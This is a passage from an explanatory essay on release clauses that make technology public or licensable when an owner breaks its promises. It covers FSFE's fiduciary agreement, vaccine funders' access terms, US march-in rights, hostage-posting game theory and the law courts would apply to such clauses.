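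The first project to sign FSFE's agreement was Bacula, a program for backing up computers, whose founder, Kern Sibbald, signed in November 2006. The agreement ended in March 2015 at Sibbald's request. In its statement, FSFE (2015) said it could "only regret" his decision and did not mention any breach on its own part. That August, FSFE announced that it would transfer the copyright it held back to Sibbald. In return, Sibbald and the company Bacula Systems agreed that future contributors would get protections like those in the old agreement, and Sibbald renewed a commitment to keep the community version free.

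So the rights went back to an author without the trigger being met. The other contributors had relied on an independent trustee, but most of their protection now came from promises by the project's founder. FSFE said it would keep acting for contributors who wanted it to. According to its *Fiduciary Licence Agreement (FLA)* page, FSFE has since stopped taking on new projects and offers the agreement's text for others to use with their own trustees.

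### Health funders' access terms

A charity that pays for a vaccine worries instead that the developer will lose interest if the outbreak ends or if the people who need the vaccine are too poor to make it profitable.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its contracts can include a "public health licence", which lets CEPI have another company develop or make the vaccine if the original developer cannot or will not. The Gates Foundation's "global access" terms require those it funds to make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people who need them most in developing countries. To support this, the foundation can take a licence to the funded work and the existing technology it depends on, which it can pass on to others.

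Deciding whether these triggers have been met takes judgement. A developer that is six months late may have abandoned the vaccine or may have run into an ordinary technical problem, and the contract has to specify how the two sides settle which it is. The funder acts as custodian and is better equipped for the job than most, because it has money and scientific staff and has followed the project throughout. It also has a reason to be lenient, because it will want to work with the same developers again.

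The clause releases the technology to a manufacturer that the funder chooses, for a limited purpose such as supplying poorer countries. The developer can often keep its market in rich countries, which makes the clause easier to accept.

The weak point of these clauses is speed, because a new vaccine manufacturer needs cell lines, production records and people who know the process, and must satisfy a regulator that its product is as good as the original. A licence might take effect in a day, but the first dose could still be a year or more away. A funder that is serious about the clause would have a second manufacturer trained before anyone defaults. As with escrow, many of the contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often a funder has invoked the terms or settled a problem by mentioning them.

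### March-in rights

The US government has a much broader clause of this sort, with a public record of its use. Before 1980 the government owned about 30,000 patents and, by one estimate that Contreras cites, only 5% were ever licensed to industry. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they made with federal money. In exchange, the agency that funded an invention can "march in" and require the owner to license it to someone else. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself.

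The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) sets out the four triggers. An agency may act if the owner is not taking effective steps towards "practical application" of the invention, if "action is necessary to alleviate health or safety needs" that the owner is not meeting, if the owner is not meeting public-use requirements in federal regulations, or if someone has broken the Act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

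Most of the argument has been about price. The Act defines practical application to include making an invention's benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms". Campaigners say that a drug few people can afford fails that test. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of US medical research, has held that being on the market is enough.

Two administrations have tried to settle whether price can justify marching in, and they took opposite positions. In January 2021 the standards agency NIST proposed a rule that price alone could never justify it, but later dropped the rule. In December 2023 NIST proposed guidance that would let agencies consider price. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NIST had no timeline for finishing that guidance. No court has interpreted the triggers either, because no agency has ever used them.

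A march-in licence covers only patents that came from federal funding, goes to a particular applicant, and may require royalties. GAO describes a study of 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022. Of these, 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, but federally funded patents completely covered only 18 of the 68. A generic manufacturer with a march-in licence for one of the other 50 could still infringe the drug's remaining patents.

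The march-in process is also slow. KEI's *Timeline regard Bayh-Dole march-in right requests* notes that Congress amended the Act in 1984 to let owners appeal, and that the licence must wait until the appeals end. When the health department refused a petition over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi in 2023, one of its reasons was that the proceedings would take too long given the time left on the patents. The last of the three patents at issue expires in August 2027.

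GAO counts about a dozen march-in petitions and says agencies declined all of them. There is no official list. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group that filed several of the petitions, lists thirteen, not counting appeals, general calls for action from politicians, and a patient's request to join an existing case.

| Year | Technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | CellPro's bone marrow device | NIH refused |
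| 1999 | ddI, an HIV drug | A health official refused by letter |
| 1999 | Ventana's genetic tests | Ventana got a licence in a settlement |
| 2002 | Berkeley HeartLab's heart disease test | KEI gives no decision |
| 2004 | Ritonavir, an HIV drug | NIH refused, after the maker partly reversed a price rise |
| 2004 | Latanoprost, a glaucoma drug | NIH refused |
| 2007 | Emtricitabine, an HIV drug | The Federal Trade Commission declined to decide |
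| 2010 | Fabrazyme, for Fabry disease | NIH refused |
| 2012 | Ritonavir again | NIH refused |
| 2016 | Xtandi | NIH refused, and refused again on appeal |
| 2017 | Zinbryta, for multiple sclerosis | The makers withdrew the drug |
| 2019 | Xtandi again, to the US Army | The defence department declined |
| 2020 | Remdesivir, an antiviral | KEI gives no decision |

Some of the petitions still got results, as KEI's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights* describes. Ventana got its licence after the energy department spent thirty months establishing the facts. In the first ritonavir case, the manufacturer, Abbott, had raised the price by 400% in December 2003. Faced with a petition, it offered to undo the increase for federal programmes, which then covered roughly 70% of the patients on HIV drugs. By KEI's account, the government also used the power as leverage in 2001, without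 any petition, to get an open licence to stem-cell patents held by a Wisconsin foundation.

KEI wants agencies to use march-in rights and has an interest in showing that they work. Abbott might have backed down because of bad publicity alone. But several people GAO interviewed also valued march-in rights for the leverage they give, and the Ventana settlement is hard to explain without those rights.

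Refusals have also had harmful effects. CellPro went bankrupt after NIH turned it down, and its device disappeared from the market. NIH also refused the Fabrazyme petition, although the manufacturer was rationing the only approved treatment for a rare disease. KEI says that several US patients fell ill because of the shortage and that one died. Few petitions are likely to show a clearer unmet health need.

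One explanation is that the custodian has other goals. NIH wants companies to take up the inventions it funds, and universities say companies would be more reluctant to do so if agencies marched in over prices. All 52 universities' comments on the 2023 guidance opposed it. An agency that shares this fear will find a reason to wait each time, even if it thinks the petitioner has a point.

### The threat against Harvard

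In August 2025 the Trump administration, already in a series of disputes with Harvard University, threatened to use the power, apparently for a different purpose. On 8 August the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Harvard's president that the university had failed "to live up to its obligations to the American taxpayer", as IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reported. He announced a review of all of Harvard's federally funded research. According to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*, he also said that the department had begun a march-in process and might take ownership of patents or license them to others.

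According to Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*, a law firm's newsletter, the letter alleged that Harvard had disclosed inventions late, neglected the preference for US industry, and not done enough to put inventions to use. The disclosure allegation was potentially the most serious. As Contreras explains, the government may take title to an invention that a university fails to disclose in reasonable time, whereas marching in only forces the owner to grant licences.

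Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that there was "no articulation of any legal theory" and that the motive seemed clearly political. Justin Mendoza, whose organisation campaigns for march-in rights on medicines, also thought this looked like an abuse of those rights, because the letter did not identify any particular product that was overpriced or in short supply. The law also gives the power to the agency that funded the invention, so the Commerce Department could not march in by itself on a patent that came from NIH money.

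Six months later, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. Harvard may have broken some of the rules, since a university with thousands of inventions could easily miss a deadline. When a technical violation is enough to trigger release, a custodian that has other quarrels with the owner can nearly always find a breach, and can then offer to overlook it in return for something unrelated. An owner who expects this has less reason to keep the promise.

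### Which triggers are clear, and which have led to a release

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What is released, and to whom | Speed | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escrow | Insolvency (clear); poor support (disputable) | The agent if nobody objects, otherwise an arbitrator or court | Source code, to one customer | Quick if nobody objects | Agents do release code; no reliable count |
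| LOT Network | Transfer to a company that meets a revenue test (clear) | Nobody in advance; a court if there is a lawsuit | Patent licence, to members | Immediate | Takes effect without notice; no count |
| Fiduciary agreement 1.1 | Breach of free-software principles (disputable) | Nobody | Copyright, to each author | Immediate | None known; Bacula's rights went back by agreement |
| Fiduciary agreement 2.0 | Use of an unapproved licence (clear) | Each author | Copyright, to each author | On written notice | None known |
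| CEPI and Gates Foundation | Developer does not deliver (disputable) | The funder, subject to the contract | Licence and know-how, to a chosen manufacturer | Slow, because production has to move | Mostly confidential |
| March-in rights | Four statutory tests (mostly disputable) | The funding agency, subject to appeal | Patent licence, to an applicant | Years | About a dozen petitions, no releases |

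Owners lose least under the clauses with clear triggers. A bankrupt supplier has little use for its secrecy, and a LOT member gives up only the extra money that a troll might have paid for its old patents, so neither had a strong reason to resist a precise definition. March-in rights threaten valuable drug monopolies, and their wording has stayed vague, the procedure is long, and the custodian has always declined to act. The Qt agreement is unusual because it combines a fairly clear trigger with a release that would cost the owner a lot of money.

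## When the threat of release deters an owner

A release clause can protect users even if nobody ever invokes it, provided the owner expects to lose more from a release than it would gain by breaking its promise. Economists call this posting a hostage, which means that one party agrees to forfeit something it values if it cheats.

Some valuable things make poor hostages because the holder is tempted to keep them. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman imagines a buyer who agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month at ten dollars each. The buyer may back out if someone else offers rice at eight dollars. A cash deposit would discourage that, but it would also tempt the seller to keep the money and sell the rice to another customer. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to hand over something precious to him and useless to the seller, such as his eldest son.

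A public release comes close to this ideal, because the owner loses its exclusivity and the custodian gets only what everyone else gets. If the custodian may instead license the technology to a single company for a fee, the arrangement is closer to the cash deposit.

Williamson (1983) observed in *Credible Commitments* that commitments of this sort appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. KDE's desktop was such an investment, because code written for Qt would have been worth much less with any other toolkit.

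### Why an owner would agree to it

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009), a survey of the research, starts from a simple trust game. In a version with invented payoffs, a device maker is deciding whether to build its products on an owner's toolkit. If it doesn't, both companies get 10. If it does and the owner deals fairly, both get 30. If the owner exploits the device maker instead, the owner gets 50 and the device maker gets nothing. An owner that cares only about money will exploit the device maker to get 50 rather than 30. The device maker foresees this and doesn't build on the toolkit, so both get 10 instead of 30.

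Now suppose the owner can first pledge something it values at 25, which it will lose if it exploits the device maker. It would then get 50 − 25 = 25 from exploiting the device maker, less than the 30 it gets from dealing fairly, so the device maker can safely build. In general, the pledge has to be worth more to the owner than the extra profit from exploitation, which is 20 here. The owner also gains from the pledge, because it ends up with 30 instead of 10. A company might therefore offer a release clause voluntarily.

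In this simple game a bigger hostage is never worse, because an owner that keeps its word never loses its hostage. Raub considers that implausible and describes a fuller model in which an honest party can lose its hostage through bad luck, and so refuses to pledge too much. If the honest owner in the example had a 10% chance of losing its hostage, it would pledge at most 200, because with a larger hostage the expected loss would exceed the 20 it gains from the device maker's trust.

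A pledge can also show users whether an owner is reliable, but only if a reliable owner gives up less by pledging than an unreliable one. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job. The purchase weakens his bargaining position with other employers, which matters only if he expects an offer from one. Similarly, signing a release clause lowers the price an owner could get from a buyer who planned to close the technology, so an owner who isn't considering such a sale gives up little by signing.

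### What happened in experiments

Raub and Keren (1993) tested a model of this kind empirically in *Hostages as a commitment device*. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) describes several experiments based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Summarizing the first paper and two later studies, Raub reports that hostages had a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensated the victim.

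This finding is a problem for Friedman's advice, because if a hostage compensates its holder, the holder may want to seize it. A release clause can avoid this by giving the technology to the users, which makes up for some of their loss, and leaving the decision to release it to a custodian that gains nothing extra.

In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) tested a related idea, that people can win trust by giving others damaging information about themselves. They recruited 186 students in Bologna and paired them at random in each round. Both players chose whether to join a venture. If either stayed out, each got €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss decided who controlled the proceeds. That player could share them, for €6.50 each, or cheat by taking €8.50 and leaving the other with a loss of €1. After eight rounds, the researchers labelled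 the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves".

For some of the students, the researchers then added a penalty. A player who had joined a venture with a known hawk could afterwards pay €0.50 to make the hawk lose €4. Cheating earned the hawk only €2 extra, so the penalty was large enough to satisfy Raub's condition, and a hawk who revealed the label was in effect posting a hostage.

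When the computer revealed everyone's label, hawks cooperated with each other more often if the penalty was available. When the students could choose whether to reveal their labels, pairs of hawks who both revealed them cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. But most hawks hid their labels, and they did so even more often with the penalty than without it.

The high cooperation among the volunteers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the few hawks who volunteered may have already meant to cooperate. The improvement under automatic disclosure doesn't have this problem, though hawks still fell well short of doves. Students playing for a few euros are also a poor guide to how a company's directors would behave. For release clauses, the most useful result may be that most hawks were reluctant to volunteer, which suggests that an owner may refuse to make itself vulnerable even when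 it would profit from the resulting trust.

It might help a nervous owner to begin by pledging one old version of its technology and add more as users commit themselves. *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2017) reports an experiment in which players could increase the damage that a partner's punishment would do to them. Some could do this gradually, depending on what the partner did, and others all at once. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options.

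### Putting numbers on the threat

An owner deciding whether to break its promise will also consider how likely a release is and how long it would take. The model below is only an illustration, with made-up figures.

Let *G* be the owner's gain from misconduct and *L* its loss if the release happened immediately. Let *q* be the chance that the release happens at all, and *d* the share of the loss that remains after the delay. The threat deters the owner if

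*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose the owner would gain 100 from misconduct and lose 400 from an immediate release, and that it estimates a 50% chance of release if it misbehaves. If a delayed release would still cause 80% of that loss, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 400 = 160. This is more than the gain of 100, so the owner does better by keeping its promise.

Whether *d* is near 0.8 depends on how fast the technology ages. After a wait of fifteen months, the minimum under the Qt agreement, about 80% of the value remains if the technology loses half its value every four years, but only about 18% remains if it loses half every six months. In the second case, the expected loss falls to about 35, and misconduct is profitable. Even a certain release would cost this owner only about 71.

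These figures apply if the custodian can release only what existed when the owner broke its promise. The result changes if the clause also covers later versions and the owner keeps improving the technology, so that the newest version is always worth 400 to the owner.

| What the custodian can release after fifteen months | *d* | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original version, which halves in value every four years | 0.80 | 160 | Yes |
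| The original version, which halves in value every six months | 0.18 | 35 | No |
| All versions up to six months before the release | 0.50 | 100 | Break-even |
| All versions up to three months before the release | 0.71 | 141 | Yes |
| All versions up to the day of the release | 1.00 | 200 | Yes |

The last three rows are also for a technology that halves in value every six months. For fast-moving technology, what the clause covers can therefore matter more than how quickly the procedure runs. But the custodian would also need copies of the new versions, for example through regular escrow deposits.

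The model overstates how well slow clauses deter misconduct because it assumes a fixed gain, whereas an owner usually keeps profiting until the release. An owner that earns 8 a month by overcharging captive users makes 24 if the release takes three months and 120 if it takes fifteen. Delay therefore increases the owner's gain as well as reducing its loss from the release.

### Would the custodian go through with it?

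In Raub's game the cheat loses the hostage automatically, but in practice somebody usually has to carry out the threat and may not want to. Friedman describes how King Stephen fought his cousin Matilda for the English crown in the twelfth century. John Marshall, a baron holding Newbury Castle for Matilda, promised to surrender it if no relieving army arrived within three days, and gave Stephen his son William as a hostage. Marshall then used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshall replied that he could make more sons, but Stephen let William live.

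Stephen made two mistakes that a custodian could repeat. First, he overestimated how much the hostage, William, was worth to Marshall. An owner may likewise care little about a release if it is about to abandon the product, or is so near bankruptcy that its creditors would bear the loss. Second, Stephen did not foresee that killing William would gain him nothing once Marshall had broken the promise.

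A custodian may be worse off than Stephen, because a release can hurt the people who asked for the clause. If the owner employs most of the engineers and the release destroys its revenue, the users get the code but lose the engineers who maintain it. A custodian that expects this will be tempted to settle for an apology. In the slow-moving case above, the threat works only if the owner puts the chance of a release above 31%. US agencies have turned down so many march-in petitions that a drug company would probably put the chance far lower.

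People sometimes punish others at their own expense. Gambetta and Przepiorka calculated that a purely selfish player in their experiment would never inflict the penalty, because it cost €0.50 and brought nothing back. Cooperation among hawks rose anyway, presumably because some of them feared a resentful partner. An owner might be equally afraid of a board of angry volunteers, but anger fades, and a release may come more than a year after the breach.

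A present grant makes a release more likely once the custodian has decided on one, because the owner has already signed it, but it doesn't make the custodian any more willing to choose a release.

An automatic trigger avoids the problem of a reluctant custodian, because nobody has to decide whether to act. LOT Network's licence works this way. But an automatic trigger can also go off by accident. The delay that Qt's owner considered in 2020 might have met a trigger only because of a scheduling quirk, and an automatic clause could then have released Qt even if both sides thought this absurd. Automatic triggers suit events that the owner cannot cause by mistake, such as selling a patent to a troll.

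A middle course is to release the technology on a fixed date unless a large majority of the custodian's board votes to stop it. A hesitant or badly organised board would then let the release happen, whereas under most clauses it would let the owner off. The board could still prevent an obvious mistake.

Whether the threat deters an owner also depends on the custodian. Friedman suggests that Marshall might have kept his word if Stephen had been the kind of man who carries out a threat even when it no longer serves any purpose. An organisation can acquire that reputation if it looks after many clauses. A custodian responsible for fifty technologies would have a good reason to release the first one whose owner cheated, because the other forty-nine owners would be watching. KDE's foundation looks after only Qt, so it doesn't have that reason to carry out its threat.

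### Small breaches and graded sanctions

A full release is so drastic that a custodian may save it for a catastrophe, and an owner that realises this can safely commit small breaches. Suppose each small breach is worth 20 to the owner. In the slow-moving case, a 7% chance of release would be enough to deter one, because the owner's expected loss would be about 22 (7% of 320). But if the custodian would never release the technology over a small breach, the chance is zero. Ten small breaches would then bring the owner 200, twice as much as the single large breach that the clause does deter.

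Smaller penalties are easier to impose. If the custodian could order a payment of 60 and the owner thought there was a 50% chance that it would, the expected cost would be 30, more than the gain of 20. A contract could start with a published notice, then require a payment to the affected users, then release one component or an older version, and keep full release for the worst cases. The money should not go to the custodian, because that would give the custodian a reason to find breaches.

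Under graded sanctions, an owner may breach the licence and accept the penalty whenever the breach is worth more. To prevent this, each penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of the custodian imposing it. So a breach worth 20 that the custodian punishes half the time needs a penalty above 40. Drafters also have to let the custodian skip the lower steps. Otherwise, an owner planning one very profitable breach could carry it out while the custodian worked through them.

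A dishonest owner can exploit a cure period by misbehaving for months, putting things right on the last day and keeping the profit. For that owner the chance of release is close to zero, however valuable the technology is. The contract could require the owner to hand over what it earned from the breach before the breach counts as cured. It could also shorten the cure period after a first offence and abolish it after a second.

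A severe penalty can make an owner behave worse if it has no chance to cure the breach. Once the owner knows that nothing can stop the release, it has no reason to treat its users well in the meantime. It may raise prices as far as it can, or move its best engineers to another product. An owner that can still keep its exclusivity by reforming has a reason to treat users well until the release date.

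After a full release, the owner has nothing left to lose under the clause and can keep everything it writes next closed. The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing that each new version automatically comes under the clause. They could also release the technology in parts, which leaves the owner something to protect after the first breach. Competition may also discourage further misconduct, because the owner gains less from it when users can move to a fork. This does little to protect users who depend on the owner's servers, factories or continuing research, which a fork of the code cannot replace.

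### Who else gains from a release

A release clause gives other people a reason to want the owner to fail. If the release is under a permissive licence, the owner's competitors get for free a product they would otherwise have to write or buy. They could report imaginary breaches to the custodian, pay for a lawsuit or try to get a friend onto the custodian's board. They could also cause a real trigger, by hiring away the engineers who prepare product releases if the trigger is a missed deadline, or by trying to buy the company if it is a change of control.

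False alarms of this kind weaken the deterrent as well as being unfair. Let *e* be the chance that an owner loses its technology even though it has behaved well. Good behaviour is then no longer safe, and the condition for deterrence becomes

(*q* − *e*) × *d* × *L* > *G*.

In the slow-moving case, a 10% chance of wrongful release reduces the left side from 160 to 128, which is still enough to deter the owner. At 20% it drops to 96, and the threat no longer works. A custodian that releases too readily can therefore fail to deter the owner, just like one that never acts.

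The custodian may also abuse its position. If it had a one-in-five chance of bringing about a wrongful release, the owner's expected loss would be 64, and the owner would rationally pay up to that amount to avoid the threat. The custodian might demand money or, as the Harvard dispute suggests, an unrelated concession. Raub lists expropriation among the unsolved problems of hostage posting, and suggests that where both sides can cheat, both should post hostages. For example, a custodian that made an accusation in bad faith could forfeit its role and have to pay the owner's costs.

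Drafters can also limit these abuses by keeping the owner's competitors off the custodian's board, forbidding the custodian to accept payment for dropping a case, and making it publish every notice it sends. They can excuse delays that an outsider caused. The most important safeguard is probably to let the custodian bring the accusation but have a neutral panel or arbitrator decide whether the trigger has occurred.

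Investors will pay less for a company that has signed a release clause. Part of that discount is desirable, because the clause is meant to make exploiting the users unprofitable. A buyer that planned to make 100 by exploiting them would have paid up to 100 more for an owner free to let it do so. The rest of the discount reflects the risk of a wrongful release, which is a real cost. With a 10% risk, the honest owner in the slow-moving case expects to lose 32, so it should sign only if the users' trust is worth more than that.

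The risk of a mistaken release can also discourage an owner from improving its technology. This is worse if the clause covers later versions, because each improvement adds to what the owner could lose. When technology ages quickly, a clause that excludes later versions may not deter misconduct, but one that includes them puts the company's new research at risk. Fewer mistaken releases would ease this problem, which is another argument for a neutral panel.

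But a panel hearing delays release. In the earlier example, the technology halves in value every six months. If the clause covers only the original version and the custodian can release it after three months' notice, the owner's expected loss is 141 and the owner behaves. A six-month hearing extends the wait to nine months and cuts the expected loss to 71, so the owner cheats. The hearing is worth having only if it also makes a justified release much more likely. The chance of release would have to be at least about 71% to deter the owner, and at 90% the expected loss would be 127.

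## Whether courts would enforce a release

An owner that expects to win in court has little to fear from a release clause, so the chance of release in the model above depends partly on the law. Most of the cases below are English or American, because companies often choose those laws for their contracts. None concerns a clause like KDE's, so they suggest how a judge would reason about one but are not direct precedents.

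### Damages, court orders and penalties

When an owner breaks a promise to publish its code after a trigger, a court may not force it to publish. English and American judges usually award money for a broken contract, and order specific performance (making the party do what it promised) only if money would be an inadequate substitute. A custodian can make a good case that money would be inadequate. A non-profit foundation loses no revenue when the code stays closed, so its damages might be close to nothing, and it could not use them to buy the missing code because nobody else sells it.

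Judges also avoid orders that they would have to supervise. In Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open for the rest of its lease. Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity, which can bring the parties back to court repeatedly, from an order to achieve a result. A court is therefore more likely to order an owner to publish a set of files, which is a result, than to maintain them for five years, which is an activity. A drafter who wants maintenance after a release should get the owner to pay for it in advance rather than rely on a judge to order it.

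The parties can state in the contract that money would be inadequate, as section 13 of the Qt agreement does. English and American judges give such statements weight but do not have to follow them. KDE's foundation probably needs the statement less than most custodians would, because Norwegian law governs its agreement and treats performance as an ordinary remedy.

The rule against penalties is a harder problem, because a clause meant to deter an owner looks a lot like a penalty. The leading English case is Cavendish v Makdessi (2015). Mr Makdessi sold control of a Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and could be made to sell his other shares cheaply. He did break it, and the UK Supreme Court enforced both terms. Under its test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment out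 of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation, and the buyer had a strong interest in protecting the goodwill it had paid for.

American courts are less willing to enforce clauses meant to deter a breach. They enforce a fixed sum for breach if it is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. In Lake River v Carborundum (1985), a company had promised to send a minimum quantity of abrasive powder for bagging and to pay the full price for any shortfall. The formula did not deduct what the bagging firm saved by not doing the work, so Judge Posner refused to enforce it, although he doubted that sophisticated companies needed the protection.

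The difference matters for the graded payments in the previous section. There, a payment of 60 deterred a breach worth 20 to the owner, and it had to be that large because the custodian would impose it only half the time. Suppose each breach costs the users 25. An American judge would compare 60 with 25 and probably refuse to enforce the payment, since the parties may not inflate the sum to make up for breaches that go unpunished. An English judge would ask whether 60 was out of all proportion to the users' interest in an honest owner, and might well allow it.

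A release can be challenged as a penalty even though it takes away exclusivity rather than money. In Jobson v Johnson (1989), a man bought shares in Southend United football club by instalments and agreed to hand them back at a low fixed price if he defaulted. The English Court of Appeal treated the duty to hand them back as a penalty. American courts, too, are reluctant to enforce a condition if one side would forfeit something far more valuable than the promise it broke.

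A drafter can reduce the risk by making the trigger an event instead of a breach, because the English rule against penalties applies only to the consequences of breaking a contract. Qt's main triggers are events of this kind, such as twelve months passing without a free edition. A judge may still consider the clause's substance over its wording, so the contract should also record why the users need the protection and what they have invested in reliance on it.

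A present grant largely spares the custodian from seeking a court order. But an owner that receives three months' notice has time to ask for a temporary injunction. The owner can argue that a mistaken release could not be undone, since nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it, and a cautious judge might freeze the release until trial. The contract could require the owner to deposit money to cover users' losses during a freeze, or send the dispute to a panel with a short deadline.

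The grant helps less with the rule against penalties. An owner could say that it loses the same exclusivity whether the licence dates from the signing or from the breach. The custodian would reply that the owner never sold or kept an unconditional monopoly, so the release takes away nothing that the bargain had given it. Cavendish gives that reply some support, because some of the judges saw the lost instalments as an adjustment to the price, but a court might still reject it.

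### Who may sue

If the custodian will not enforce the clause, a user may want to. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, though most legal systems make an exception for outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit. The Software Freedom Conservancy is testing how far that exception goes in California.

The Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained software under version 2 of the GPL, which requires a distributor to supply the source code. It judged Vizio's response inadequate and sued in 2021 as a customer, claiming a right to the code under a licence between Vizio and the programmers. It did not claim to have written the software.

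Vizio first argued that the Software Freedom Conservancy's contract claim was really a copyright claim, which only the copyright holders could bring. The Orange County Superior Court rejected this argument in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2023). Federal copyright law displaces a state contract claim that merely repeats the right to control copying, but not one with an "extra element". A promise to hand over source code is such an element, because copyright law gives nobody a right to receive code.

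The judge then applied California's three-part test for whether an outsider can sue to enforce a contract. The outsider must benefit from the contract, giving the outsider that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the last part and warned of tens of thousands of lawsuits. The judge answered that allowing recipients to sue was "both essential and necessary to achieve these objectives". Copyright holders would bear the whole cost of enforcing the source-code term and get no real benefit, so they had little reason to enforce it.

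The order compares them to the wife's estate in an old New York case, Seaver v. Ransom. A husband promised his dying wife that he would leave money to her niece, but he did not. The wife's estate could have sued, but only the niece stood to gain.

This was encouraging for the Conservancy, but the judge had decided only that the question deserved a trial. Two years later, on 4 December, the same judge provisionally found that Vizio had a duty to supply the code, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). The final ruling, in February 2026, was more cautious. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), a law firm's client note, the judge found that customers' right to sue was unsettled and depended partly on disputed evidence about the licence's intent and scope.

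The February ruling also left a second theory for the jury. The television's menu allegedly offered the source code on request, and the Conservancy says one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. If so, Vizio contracted directly with the Conservancy. The two sides disagree about who made the request and when. The trial was due in August 2026, and the Conservancy later listed it for "late 2026".

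A user of a technology with a release clause might have a harder time in court than the Conservancy. The owner could argue that the parties appointed a custodian so that nobody else would sue. The California Supreme Court has refused to let an outsider sue where the contracting party was fully able to do so, although the judge in the Vizio case declined to read that as a general rule.

The contract can specify who may enforce it. In England, a 1999 statute lets someone outside the contract enforce a term if the contract says so and identifies them by name, class or description, such as "anyone who distributes software built on the toolkit". To limit lawsuits, the drafter could let users sue only if the custodian has failed to act within, say, ninety days, and only for an order to release the technology. Baker Botts notes that the Conservancy may struggle to prove financial harm anyway, though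 the court could still order Vizio to provide the code.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Whoever runs a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and a technology usually sells for more if it is still exclusive. US law allows them to reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. In Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers (1985), a federal appeals court held that a company lost its right to use a metal-coating process when the process's bankrupt owner rejected the licence.

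In 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a licensee keep its rights to patents, copyrights and trade secrets for the rest of the licence when the licensor goes bankrupt, if it keeps paying any royalties. The section protects those rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing and does not entitle the licensee to updates or support. A custodian with a present grant can show that its licence existed before the filing, but one with only a promise of a future licence would first have to persuade the judge that it had any rights for the section to protect.

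Section 365(n) can also help a custodian get the files. If the licence, or an agreement supplementary to it, entitles the licensee to a copy of the technology, the bankrupt owner's managers must provide one on written request. Drafters therefore usually state that an escrow agreement is supplementary to the licence.

Congress left trademarks out of the section, and for thirty years courts disagreed about whether licensees could keep using a trademark after its bankrupt owner rejected the licence. The Supreme Court settled the question in Mission Product v. Tempnology (2019). Tempnology had licensed its brand to Mission and then rejected the licence in bankruptcy. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that rejecting a contract has the same effect as breaking it, so the owner cannot take back the rights it granted. A release clause could therefore include permission to use the product's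 name for a transitional period, and that permission should survive the owner's bankruptcy too.

The simplest clause, "if the owner goes bankrupt, the technology becomes public", is one of the hardest to enforce. US courts applying the Bankruptcy Code generally disregard terms that end or change a company's rights merely because it has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. English law has a similar principle against arrangements that strip assets from an insolvent company, though in Belmont Park v BNY (2011) the UK Supreme Court upheld a term that the parties had agreed in good faith for commercial reasons.

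Drafters avoid this problem by choosing an event that would matter even if the owner were solvent, such as a year without a new version. In the United States, the custodian should also ask the bankruptcy judge before publishing, because a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most actions against the company's property, and the owner's creditors will argue that its exclusive control of the technology is part of that property.

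A sale outside bankruptcy is less dangerous to a custodian with a present grant. Under US law, a written and signed non-exclusive copyright licence prevails over a later sale of the copyright, and the buyer of a patent takes it subject to existing licences. But a promise to license future versions binds only the company that made it, unless the buyer takes it on.

A bankruptcy judge can approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests, and a licensee that does not object may lose its rights. In Precision Industries v. Qualitech Steel (2003), a tenant lost its rights this way when the property it leased was sold. A custodian that has been dormant for years and has to ask the owner's employees for help with its bank account could easily miss the deadline to object.

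### Triggers a judge can apply

A trigger such as misuse of power is harder for a judge to apply than one such as twelve months without a release, which mostly requires checking dates. To find misuse, the judge needs a standard for how a powerful owner should behave, and the contract may not provide one.

Courts occasionally find a term too vague to enforce. In Scammell v Ouston (1941), the House of Lords found no binding contract for a van sold "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms varied widely and the parties had not chosen any. Modern judges try hard to save commercial agreements, so a clause about misuse of power would probably survive. The bigger risk is that a judge would read the clause narrowly. If an owner cut off a customer that had criticised it, the owner would say that the customer was a credit risk, and a judge who knew that enforcing the release would destroy a valuable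 monopoly might give the owner the benefit of the doubt.

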